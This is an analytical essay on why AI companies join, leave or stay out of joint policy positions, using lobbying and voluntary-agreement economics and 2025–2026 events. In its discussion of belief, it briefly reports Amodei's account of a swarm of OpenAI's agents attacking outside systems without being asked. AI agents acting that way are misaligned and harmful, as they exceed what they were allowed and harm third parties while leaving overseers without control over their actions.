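# Why AI companies join, defect from or hold out on collective policy positions

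## The companies and the ways they take positions together

AI companies lobby governments over the rules that will bind them, often jointly. They fund trade associations, sign open letters, and make safety pledges together. A collective position is a policy stance or pledge that several companies take together. Many of these positions are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law requires and that carry no legal penalty of their own. A company can decline to join such a pledge, leave it later, or remain a signatory and do nothing. Companies' reasons for choosing among these options affect how long a safety pledge lasts once keeping it becomes expensive.

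### The companies

Eight companies account for most of the story, and they sell rather different things.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so customers can use ChatGPT or Claude but never receive the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can run the model and change it. OpenAI has published a few open-weight models, while Anthropic sells only closed ones. Free models nearly as good as the best closed ones would threaten the prices both companies can charge, as 吕 (2026) argued in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

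Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta added AI models to existing businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing (renting out computers), and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. A cloud company that loses a customer to someone else's model may still rent that customer the computers to run it. 吕 argues that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, supports open weights partly because selling access to open models on its own cloud protects it from depending on one supplier. Meta has given away its Llama models for years, which makes it harder for rivals with closed models to sell subscriptions.

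xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot. It merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, though much of the press still uses the old name. Nvidia sells the chips on which most of the others train and run their models. More companies running their own models means more customers for Nvidia, and export controls mean fewer.

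Companies that train the most capable general models are called frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong on any list of them, and xAI and Meta are usually included.

Ownership does not reliably predict which companies will side with each other. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but Masnick writes on the blog Techdirt that Amazon alerted the US government in June 2026 to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The Trump administration responded by putting export controls on the models.

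The companies also don't need each other to lobby, and their positions can differ widely. In March 2025 the administration invited proposals for a national AI plan, and *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared what four of them asked for. OpenAI and Google both wanted federal preemption, a federal rule that displaces state laws on the same matter, but OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework in place of those laws, while Google would accept federal regulation of specific uses. All four asked for changes to the same rule on chip exports. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted more countries to have free access to American chips, Anthropic wanted tighter limits, and Google disliked the rule altogether.

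### What each form costs to join and to leave

A trade association lobbies on behalf of the companies that fund it. In early September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, wrote to two congressional committees asking them to strip three chip-export bills from the annual defense bill. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes an ITI spokesperson describing this as the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". Members pay dues and give up some control, since the association's letters represent them whether or not they would have written the same thing. But a company can also let the association oppose a popular bill while keeping its own name out of the news. An association can also support one company's dispute in the industry's name, as the Computer & Communications Industry Association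 did in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026). A member that leaves loses its say over the next letter, and people in Washington will take its departure as a statement.

Joint letters are much easier to join, since signers pay no dues and nobody checks what they do afterwards. On July 24, 2026, a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which asked US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signers conceded "real and distinct risks", chiefly that a developer loses control of weights once they are released. A company can't exactly resign from a letter, so a signer that changes its mind has to contradict itself in public.

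Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on documentation and risk-assessment duties. In return, they get an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing also identifies them to a regulator. A voluntary accord can require far less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that withdrew would break no law, but it would be going against the president who hosted the signing.

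Shared political funds take the most money. They are usually super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks formed around AI. Leading the Future supports light regulation and federal preemption, and its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First favors stronger safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift to Public First's affiliated group, Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million, according to *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation* (Fast Company Middle East).

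The donors kept some distance from the spending. Brockman gave as an individual, so OpenAI can disown the fund. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic stipulated that its money not go to elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First. Meta set up its own political funds. A company can leave a shared fund by no longer giving to it, but it cannot recover money already spent. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary in the state in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

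### Joining, defecting and holding out

Joining means signing or publicly backing a collective position, at launch or later. The open-weights letter appeared with 25 names. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI signed within about a day. By July 26, Google had also joined, and the list had grown to 50, by the count in IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026).

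Defecting means leaving a collective position after joining it. Anthropic did so openly in September 2026, when it quit ITI over the letter on chip exports. It supported all three bills that ITI wanted removed. A company can also defect quietly, for example by staying on a pledge to publish safety tests with every new model but releasing one without them. Quiet defection is much harder for outsiders to detect and may well be more common.

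Holding out means declining to join a collective position that comparable companies have joined. Anthropic held out on the open-weights letter, and *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the only frontier developer to do so. A company can also hold out in part, as xAI did when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code.

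Some companies don't sign, and their reasons are easy to misread. Amazon was not on the open-weights letter's list of signatories on July 26 either, and Forbes, as cited by IT之家, attributed this to Amazon's stake in Anthropic. That may be right. But 吕 gave a sensible explanation for OpenAI's absence from the same letter, citing its closed-model business and its plans to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI signed at almost the same time that explanation was published.

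### Free-riding

Free-riding means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or lobbying without sharing the cost. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each delay a new model for extra safety testing. Delaying costs a company 4 units in lost sales. Each delay also makes a disaster that would discredit the whole industry less likely, which is worth 3 units to both companies, whether or not the other delays. If both delay, each gains 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only A delays, A ends with 3 − 4 = −1 and B with 3.

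| A's gain, B's gain | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A releases | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by releasing than by not releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 0, although both would prefer 2. Lobbying can work the same way, because if an association wins federal preemption, companies that never paid dues benefit too.

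The result depends on the numbers, though. If holding back were worth 5 to a company, perhaps because its customers pay extra for caution, it would hold back whatever its rival did. Real companies seem to face both situations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, but left limits on the speed of AI progress to industry-wide coordination.

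### Chronology

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed and Musk endorsed.
- March 2025: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic publish conflicting proposals for US policy.
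- July–August 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sign the EU code; xAI signs one chapter and Meta refuses.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches with about $100 million.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a lighter transparency law, with Anthropic's support and over OpenAI's objections.
- December 2025: President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
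- July 2026: Employees of frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI progress.
- July 24, 2026: The open-weights letter appears.
- September 8, 2026: News breaks that Anthropic is leaving ITI.
- September 12, 2026: The heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorse a slower pace within nine hours, by the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
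- September 25, 2026: A US appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
- October 2026: Anthropic promises to revise its draft of an AI safety bill after a leak angers safety advocates, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
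- November 3, 2026: Most Republicans whom either AI political network backed in close races lose in the midterm elections.

### Four explanations

Observers explain this record in four main ways. The explanations' predictions are often the same while conditions are stable and differ mostly when conditions change.

The simplest explanation is commercial interest. Companies support rules that help them sell, and sometimes rules that hurt them but hurt their competitors much more, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. On this view, a company's position changes when its business does. Anthropic would sign letters in favor of open weights if it gave away its models, and Meta would lose interest in such letters if it stopped giving away its own. A company would keep a safety pledge only as long as the pledge cost little or attracted customers.

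A company may also volunteer to make legislation less likely or milder, or in the hope that lawmakers will copy the voluntary version. Pledges should then become more common when a strict bill looks likely to pass and weaken when the threat recedes, unless a law takes over their content first. Berkowitz read the September slowdown call partly as a response to possible legislation. It came 51 days before the midterms, while members of Congress were pressing to stay in session and act on AI.

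The companies' own staff describe the free-riding problem as a fear of acting alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees signed, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If this is right, a commitment holds while rivals match it and someone can verify that they do. One visible breach or a strong competitor outside the agreement could undo it. Amodei has argued, for example, that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

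The last explanation is belief, together with pressure from staff who share it and could take their skills elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a company will keep its position even when doing so becomes more damaging, but may change it abruptly after a new leader arrives, staff walk out or frightening evidence appears. Amodei cited such evidence for wanting to slow down, saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. An executive with other motives might give the same reasons, so they are weak evidence of belief on their own. Anthropic's exit from ITI could also reflect either belief or other motives. The company had asked for tighter chip controls since at least March 2025, which looks like conviction, but it sells no chips and the controls would also slow its Chinese competitors.

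## The view that companies follow commercial interest: trade associations and rivals' costs

On the commercial view, a company joins a collective position when it benefits the company's products, and leaves when it no longer does. This can hold even if executives are sincere. People who sell chips spend their days with customers whom an export rule would cut off, and the opinions they form will usually suit the company. An executive whose convictions kept costing the company sales would also struggle to keep the job.

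The view is good at explaining the positions of companies that take up several issues. Nvidia has backed open weights, and it belongs to two associations that have opposed new rules on chip exports. These causes have little in common as policy, but both help Nvidia sell chips.

Self-interest doesn't automatically get a company to lobby with others, though, since it may prefer to free-ride on their lobbying.

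### Why companies lobby at all

The economist Mancur Olson worked out this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied collective goods, which a group can't provide to some of its members without providing them to all, such as a lower tax on an industry. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs C, winning is worth V to the whole industry, and one company would receive a fraction F of V. The company will pay for the campaign by itself if F × V is larger than C.

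Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and is worth $60 million to the industry. With five equal companies, each gains $12 million, so any one of them would pay the full cost if it had to. With 60 equal companies, each gains only $1 million, so nobody pays, and together they give up a net $50 million. If one of the 60 is large enough to receive half the benefit, it will pay the full cost and the other 59 will benefit without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

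Olson argued that large groups do manage to lobby because they also sell their members something else. An association can reserve legal advice and meetings with officials for companies that pay dues, then use the dues to lobby. He called such benefits selective incentives.

Frontier AI companies are a small group by this standard. A few of them would get most of the benefit of a favorable federal law, so Olson's argument implies that they will lobby heavily. It is less useful for predicting whether they will lobby through an association, because a company willing to pay for an entire campaign can also run it alone and decide exactly what to ask for.

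### Together or alone

Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied whether companies lobby individually or through trade associations. They used the reports that US lobbyists must file, which give the client, the issue and the amount, and matched 3,448 clients to industries. For each industry, they calculated the share of spending on trade lobbying in 1999–2001 that came from individual companies rather than associations. Most industries relied heavily on one or the other. Individual companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the spending in roughly 40 to 55 percent of industries, and associations did in another 15 to 20 percent.

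They compared these shares with how easily customers could switch between an industry's products, and with how much of its output came from the four largest companies. Companies lobbied alone more often where products were hard to substitute. The individual share was 18 to 28 percentage points higher, on the scale of their statistical model, in the least substitutable third of industries than in the other two thirds. It was also about 7 points higher for every 10-point increase in the top four companies' share of output, or 3 to 4 points higher after accounting for other measures of competition.

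The effect of substitutability on actual lobbying shares is smaller than those numbers suggest, at about 4 to 6 percentage points. Because so many industries are at exactly 100 percent individual lobbying, the model estimates an underlying tendency for each industry, which can go above 100 percent or below zero. The direction of the effect stayed the same after controlling for industry size and geography, but there must be many exceptions.

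Even a modest effect in this direction is surprising, because one would expect close competitors to free-ride the most and to have the weakest associations. Bombardini and Trebbi explain the effect with a model of two domestic companies, each facing a foreign rival that makes an identical product. Each company can lobby for a tariff on its own product, or the two can form an association and lobby for a common tariff. Either way, a company charges its production cost plus the tariff that protects it.

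Three quantities matter:

- *a* is the gap between production cost and the price at which nobody buys.
- *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable the two domestic products are. When the other company raises its price by $1, a company can raise its own by *s* dollars without losing sales.
- *λ* is the amount of lobbying needed to make the government accept one dollar of harm to the public.

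The resulting tariffs are:

- Alone: t = a(1 − s) / (2 + λ − s(1 + λ))
- Together: T = a / (2(1 + λ))

With a at $100 and λ at 1, a company lobbying alone gets a tariff of $33 if the products are unrelated (s = 0), which is also the best level for the pair when they split the cost of lobbying. The association gets only $25 because each member weighs the full cost of pushing the tariff higher against its own share of the gain, which is the free-riding Olson described. If the products are nearly interchangeable (s = 0.9), the company lobbying alone gets about $8, because customers would switch to the other domestic product if only one price rose. The association still gets $25. The two methods do equally well at s = λ/(1 + λ), which is one half here.

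Differences between products can split an industry politically. In *Political Cleavages within Industry*, Kim found that much of the variation in US tariffs is between similar products in the same industry, and attributed this to companies lobbying on their own behalf.

Tariffs can protect a single product, which safety laws usually can't, so these results apply only partly to AI. They do fit the conflicting proposals that four large AI companies made in March 2025. They also fit trade groups' campaign for federal preemption, since displacing state laws helps nearly every AI company.

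Marie Hojnacki's *Interest Groups' Decisions to Join Alliances or Work Alone* (1997) covers a wider range of organizations across a handful of issues before Congress. Groups were more likely to join an alliance when they faced strong opponents, or when it already included organizations whose support was pivotal. They were more likely to work alone when they had a narrow interest in the issue and wanted control over their approach. A company that cares about only one clause of a bill therefore has good reason to write its own letter instead of sharing the drafting with many other members of an alliance.

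### How an association settles a position

When a trade association writes a letter, its staff typically draft it, committees of the members' own lobbyists comment on it, and the board gets involved if there is a serious dispute. The full membership doesn't usually vote. Larger companies tend to pay higher dues, so the staff have more reason to worry about losing them.

In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) described itself as "consensus-driven" and wrote that the letter was "not the position of any one company". ITI had 80 members at the time. Outsiders can't tell from such a letter which members asked for it and which merely allowed it.

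When members are badly divided, the association's staff are safest saying nothing. When only a few members disagree, the staff may take a position anyway, but the need for consensus still favors undemanding positions. For example, a rule might cost one member $10 million a year and be worth $3 million a year to each of four others. The four would gain $12 million together, but the association would risk losing the fifth member by endorsing the rule, and none of the four has much reason to force the issue. Members can more easily agree to oppose a rule, since they can do so for different reasons and don't have to settle on an alternative.

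The 2025 letter criticized one bill that would restrict chip exports, another that would extend export controls to computers rented over the internet, and a third that would require companies to track chips. The first and third mainly affect chipmakers and the second mainly affects cloud companies, so the joint letter served both groups. ITI also backed a government study of chip tracking and a $122 million budget increase for the bureau that enforces export controls, both of which taxpayers would pay for.

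ITI's members were less united than its letter opposing the GAIN AI Act suggested. The act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling them to China. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that two members, Microsoft and Amazon, supported it. Cloud companies were short of chips, so the act would have served their interests. The two companies may not have settled on a view by September, or they may have decided that correcting one letter wasn't worth a dispute with ITI. Both remained members despite disagreeing with the association on a bill that mattered to them.

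An association can also make arguments that a member would rather not make itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has a stake in the bill and said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and tracking might be harder for other chipmakers. If his account is right, Nvidia benefited from an objection that its own engineers didn't share.

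Members with no direct stake in a rule may support their association's position on it because their suppliers or customers are affected. Cory, Lerner and Osgood studied US climate lobbying in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition* (2021) and found that most corporate opposition to climate action came from outside the highest-emitting industries. Companies that bought from heavy emitters, or sold to them, also had reasons to object. An association that covers a whole supply chain can therefore reach a broad consensus against a rule that formally binds only a few of its members.

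### Raising rivals' costs

A company may also welcome a rule that burdens it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that wants to weaken its competitors could sell at a loss until they give up, but this is expensive, and they may outlast it. Raising their costs is often cheaper. The company can benefit even if its rivals stay in business, because rivals with higher costs will charge more or sell less. The tactic is profitable when it raises the price the company can charge by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

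Regulation can raise rivals' costs when the cost of complying is fixed. For example, a safety rule might require every developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on audits and documentation.

| $ million a year | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 10,000 | 100 |
| Profit before the rule | 2,000 | 15 |
| Cost of complying | 20 | 20 |
| Profit if both stay in business | 1,980 | −5 |
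| Profit after the small developer closes | 2,010 | 0 |

The rule costs the large developer 0.2 percent of its revenue and the small one 20 percent. In the last row, the large developer picks up $60 million of the small one's sales and keeps half of it after running costs. It gains $30 million and pays $20 million for the rule, so it ends up $10 million ahead. If it picked up less than $40 million of those sales, it would lose money on the rule and should oppose it.

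People who accuse a large developer of supporting safety rules to raise its rivals' costs can check some of these quantities. An exemption for small companies removes the motive, since the large developer would then pay $20 million and gain nothing. A developer that supports both the rule and the exemption is probably not trying to drive out small rivals, although it may still hope to burden large ones.

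Limits on chip exports are a more favorable case than the one in the table because they impose little or no direct cost on a developer that sells no chips.

### Anthropic's break with ITI

Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes a long-standing agreement between the two US parties that China should not get the most advanced AI chips, which the Trump administration then upended. Members of Congress responded with bills that would limit the administration's discretion. Three of them divided ITI:

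- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it licenses sales of sensitive chips to adversary countries, and then wait through a review period.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The bills were popular in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the second by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative group that campaigned for them. But Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. Their best chance of becoming law was as part of the defense bill that Congress passes every year.

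ITI had opposed chip tracking for at least a year. In its 2025 letter, it warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as tracking-free. In March 2026 it argued in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a mandate would suggest growing government control over American technology and drive foreign customers away. In the September 3 letter that led Anthropic to quit, ITI argued that the three bills would hurt US dominance in global markets and called the 18-month review period "an eternity", as Curi reported.

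An ITI spokesperson responded to Anthropic's exit by saying, "Our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack". Anthropic had disagreed, so its exit made this claim easier to make.

Nvidia had the most to lose from the bills. Google, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon also belonged to the association, but it is hard to say how strongly each of them felt. The association claimed its members were united, and a member that stayed quiet may have strongly opposed the bills or may not have cared much.

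Anthropic gave up some support by leaving ITI. In early March, ITI had written to express concern about the Pentagon's plan to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Telecomlive, *AI safeguards*). Two weeks later, it joined three other associations in filing a court brief in Anthropic's lawsuit over the label (TechNet, 2026). The lawsuit was still going on in September. But Olson's argument suggests that the loss was modest, because Anthropic will benefit from much of ITI's future lobbying without paying dues. ITI also couldn't take back the brief it had already filed.

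Commercial interest explains well why Anthropic supported the bills, which would hold back its Chinese competitors mainly at other companies' expense. But two of the companies that would bear that expense, Nvidia and Amazon, were major investors in Anthropic, and Nvidia makes hardware that Anthropic needs. If Anthropic had thought only of its suppliers and investors, it would have kept quiet.

The exit came when the bills were close to becoming law, so a letter against them could do more damage and leaving publicly could attract more attention. Nothing obvious about Anthropic's products changed that week, and ITI had long objected to chip tracking. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic wanting the bills for commercial reasons or out of conviction.

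The bills' prospects improved later for reasons unrelated to ITI. In November, a spying allegation against an associate of Nvidia's chief executive turned more of Congress against chip sales to China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits, as Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his support as the last approval needed to add them to the defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

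### The companies that left the Chamber of Commerce

Something similar happened to the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in 2009. The Chamber opposed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It also fought plans to regulate emissions under existing law. In August, one of its officials called for a public hearing on climate science and compared the hearing to the 1925 Scopes trial of a Tennessee teacher for teaching evolution.

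PG&E, a California utility, announced on September 22 that it was leaving the Chamber. Its chief executive, Peter Darbee, accused the Chamber of "disingenuous attempts to diminish or distort the reality" of climate change. PNM Resources, a New Mexico utility, and Exelon, the country's largest nuclear plant operator, followed within about a week. Nike gave up its board seat but kept its membership so it could argue for climate legislation in the committees. Apple quit in early October.

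Exelon is the best example for the commercial view. A price on carbon raises the cost of electricity from coal and gas, which pushes up the market price of all electricity. Nuclear plants like Exelon's receive the higher price without having to buy permits. PG&E also got much of its power from sources that emit little carbon. Waxman–Markey would have raised both companies' rivals' costs in almost exactly the way Salop and Scheffman described.

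PNM fits less well, because it burned a lot of coal. It may have counted on the free permits the bill set aside for utilities, or preferred a law it had helped to shape over whatever regulators might impose. Apple and Nike had small direct emissions and little to gain from the bill, but they had customers who cared about the climate. Concern for their reputations might explain their behavior, though that stretches the idea of a product gaining from a policy.

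Many members disagreed with the Chamber but stayed. Johnson & Johnson had asked it that spring to reflect the full range of its members' views when it commented on climate policy. Staying was reasonable for a company that relied on the Chamber for other issues, such as tax and trade. The utilities needed it less because they had their own association, the Edison Electric Institute.

The departures got a lot of press, but the Chamber didn't change its position on the bill, which died in the Senate in 2010. Such departures may even make an association's next letter harsher, because the members most likely to object are no longer on its committees.

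### Explaining positions after the fact

A skeptic will say that none of this tests the view, because an analyst can find a commercial motive for almost any position once a company has taken it. If Anthropic had stayed in ITI and opposed the chip bills, an analyst could have explained that just as easily by noting that Nvidia and Amazon had invested in it and that a company dependent on scarce hardware can't risk offending its suppliers. The findings on supply chains make this problem worse, because they let an analyst look for a motive in a company's dealings with any supplier or customer. OpenAI's initial absence from the open-weights letter also had a persuasive commercial explanation, but OpenAI later signed.

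The best way to test this view is to predict which member will leave an association first. If interest drives these decisions, it should be a member with a lot at stake in the disputed issue and little other need for the association. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and it explains more than the simple claim that companies do what is profitable. It explains why Microsoft and Amazon could support the GAIN AI Act and remain in ITI, which also lobbies on many other issues that affect their large and varied businesses. It would have been right about Exelon and PG&E, which left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009, but probably not about Apple, which left the same year.

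Among the AI companies in ITI, the same rule excludes Nvidia as a candidate to leave, because the bills would hurt it, and makes Google and Amazon unlikely to leave, because they need the association for so many other things. The other two candidates, Anthropic and OpenAI, both mainly sell access to closed models and compete with Chinese developers, but only Anthropic left ITI.

The companies' commercial interests did differ in smaller ways. OpenAI had more reason to dislike export rules in general, because it had asked in 2025 for more countries to have free access to American chips and has helped to plan large data centers abroad. But these bills were mainly about China, where OpenAI also gains if its competitors run short of chips. I think the difference in the companies' products is too small to explain their opposite choices with any confidence.

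The same reasoning predicts that voluntary safety commitments will lapse first where they delay a product and no customer has asked for them, starting at companies that are losing sales to faster competitors. A commitment that large customers write into their contracts should last much longer, even at a company whose leaders have lost interest in it.

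## The view that companies volunteer in order to avoid or shape the law

On this view, a company makes a safety pledge because a legislature might otherwise pass a stricter law. Keeping the pledge is worthwhile even if no customer cares about it, because it leads to a milder law or none at all. The company stops keeping the pledge once it no longer fears the legislature.

Volunteering can help companies avoid or shape the law even when nobody involved is cynical. Legislators may prefer a decent pledge to a statute that will be out of date within a year, and engineers may write better rules for their own models than a committee would. The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 said openly that they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

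A bill's prospects can change within weeks, so a pledge made to forestall it could weaken quickly even if the company's products and commercial interests stay the same for years.

### When a pledge pays for itself

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and a pledge would cost it 30. Without the pledge, the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 50. If the pledge cuts that chance to 10 percent, the company expects to lose 40, which is 30 for the pledge plus an expected 10 from the law.

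Then political attention moves elsewhere, and the chance of a law without the pledge falls to 20 percent.

| | Strong threat | Weak threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a law without the pledge | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a law with the pledge | 10% | 10% |
| Expected saving | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of the pledge | 30 | 30 |
| Net gain from pledging | 10 | −20 |

The company lets the pledge lapse, though its executives' views on safety may not have changed. With these numbers, the pledge stops being worthwhile when the chance that a law would pass without it drops below 40 percent, so it can lapse while the threat of a law is still considerable.

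The example leaves a lot out. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10, though a cautious company would pay extra to avoid the risk. It assumes that work done for the pledge doesn't count toward complying with the law. If the law required the same safety tests, a company that had already paid for them would lose only another 70, and the break-even point would fall from 40 to 37 percent. The example also assumes that the company can drop the pledge at no cost, but customers and staff may object, and legislators who notice may revive the bill.

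One company's pledge is also unlikely to cut the chance of a law by 40 points, since legislators rarely abandon a bill because a single company has made a pledge. Suppose the effect takes five companies, and each pledge contributes 8 points. Each company would then give up 30 to gain 8, so none would pledge, although each would be 10 better off if they all did. Officials can get around this by asking for a joint pledge and treating it as worthless if any company refuses, because each signature then decides the whole 40 points. This may be one reason governments like to announce commitments with all the large companies present.

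### Bargaining with a regulator

Economists developed these ideas to explain why polluters sometimes clean up voluntarily. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator who offers a company an agreement to cut pollution by some amount. If the company refuses, the legislature might pass a law. Each side compares the offer with what it expects to get without a deal.

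For example, suppose a law would require a company to cut pollution by 10 units at $10 million per unit. The company could make the cuts voluntarily for $8 million per unit, because it could choose its own methods. If the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, its expected cost to the company is $50 million, so the company will agree to cut up to 6.25 units. A regulator who only wants less pollution expects 5 units from the law and will accept anything above that. They can settle anywhere between 5 and 6.25 units, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of a law falls to 20 percent, the range shrinks to between 2 and 2.5 units.

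Segerson and Miceli found that a deal that benefits both sides always exists for a single company, but that its terms depend on the threat. In an earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they also considered several companies and found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000), Dawson and Segerson studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax, and found that some companies still have reason to take part while others free-ride.

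The model fits AI badly in one respect. In the model, the regulator can offer a company an agreement that takes the place of a law, but no US official can promise that Congress and fifty state legislatures will hold off on passing laws if a few companies sign a pledge. Federal preemption would come much closer to providing that assurance, which helps explain why AI companies have pursued it so persistently.

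### Keeping opponents from organizing

Companies can also volunteer before anyone offers them a deal. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, describes a game in three steps. Companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The people whom the industry harms then decide whether organizing politically is worth the money and effort. If they do organize, both sides lobby over the law.

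Suppose a campaign for a law would cost $20 million and the law would be worth $50 million to the campaigners, for a net gain of $30 million. If the companies volunteer measures worth $31 million to the campaigners, a law would add only $19 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The campaigners end up $1 million better off than if they had fought, and the companies avoid a stricter law.

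How much companies volunteer depends on how easily their opponents can organize. If organizing cost $60 million, nobody would campaign, and the companies could safely offer nothing. If it cost $5 million, the companies would have to offer measures worth more than $45 million and might prefer to risk legislation.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on US releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more in places where membership was higher. This supports the model, but those places probably also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution, so some companies may have been responding to them.

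A pledge can also be a sign that the threat of law is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to weak voluntary programs because political opposition has made a tax infeasible. The fact that companies signed a pledge doesn't show whether they were under pressure. Its terms are more informative, since a company afraid of a strict law has reason to offer demanding ones. The one-page White House accord of September 2026 looks more like the weak programs Lyon described.

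### Penalties for breaking a pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled what happens when companies may refuse to make a safety pledge but face a penalty if they make one and break it. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. Careful developers spend on safety at every step, while careless ones skip that expense and move faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have won. Developers tend to copy others who do better.

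If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, there are three possible situations:

- When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the developers earn the most in total if they are all careless.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78 percent, carefulness spreads without any help.

Punishing every careless developer helps when the risk is in the middle range, but when the risk is low it can also suppress risk-taking that benefits developers. Han and colleagues instead let developers promise each other to be careful and punished only those who broke the promise, by slowing them down. When the risk was low, developers who openly refused to promise did best. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers kept their promises, punished those who broke theirs, and were careless toward anyone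 who refused to promise, so refusing gave a rival no head start. Some promise-breakers survived if punishing them slowed the punisher just as much. Punishment by an outside institution worked about as well as punishment by rivals.

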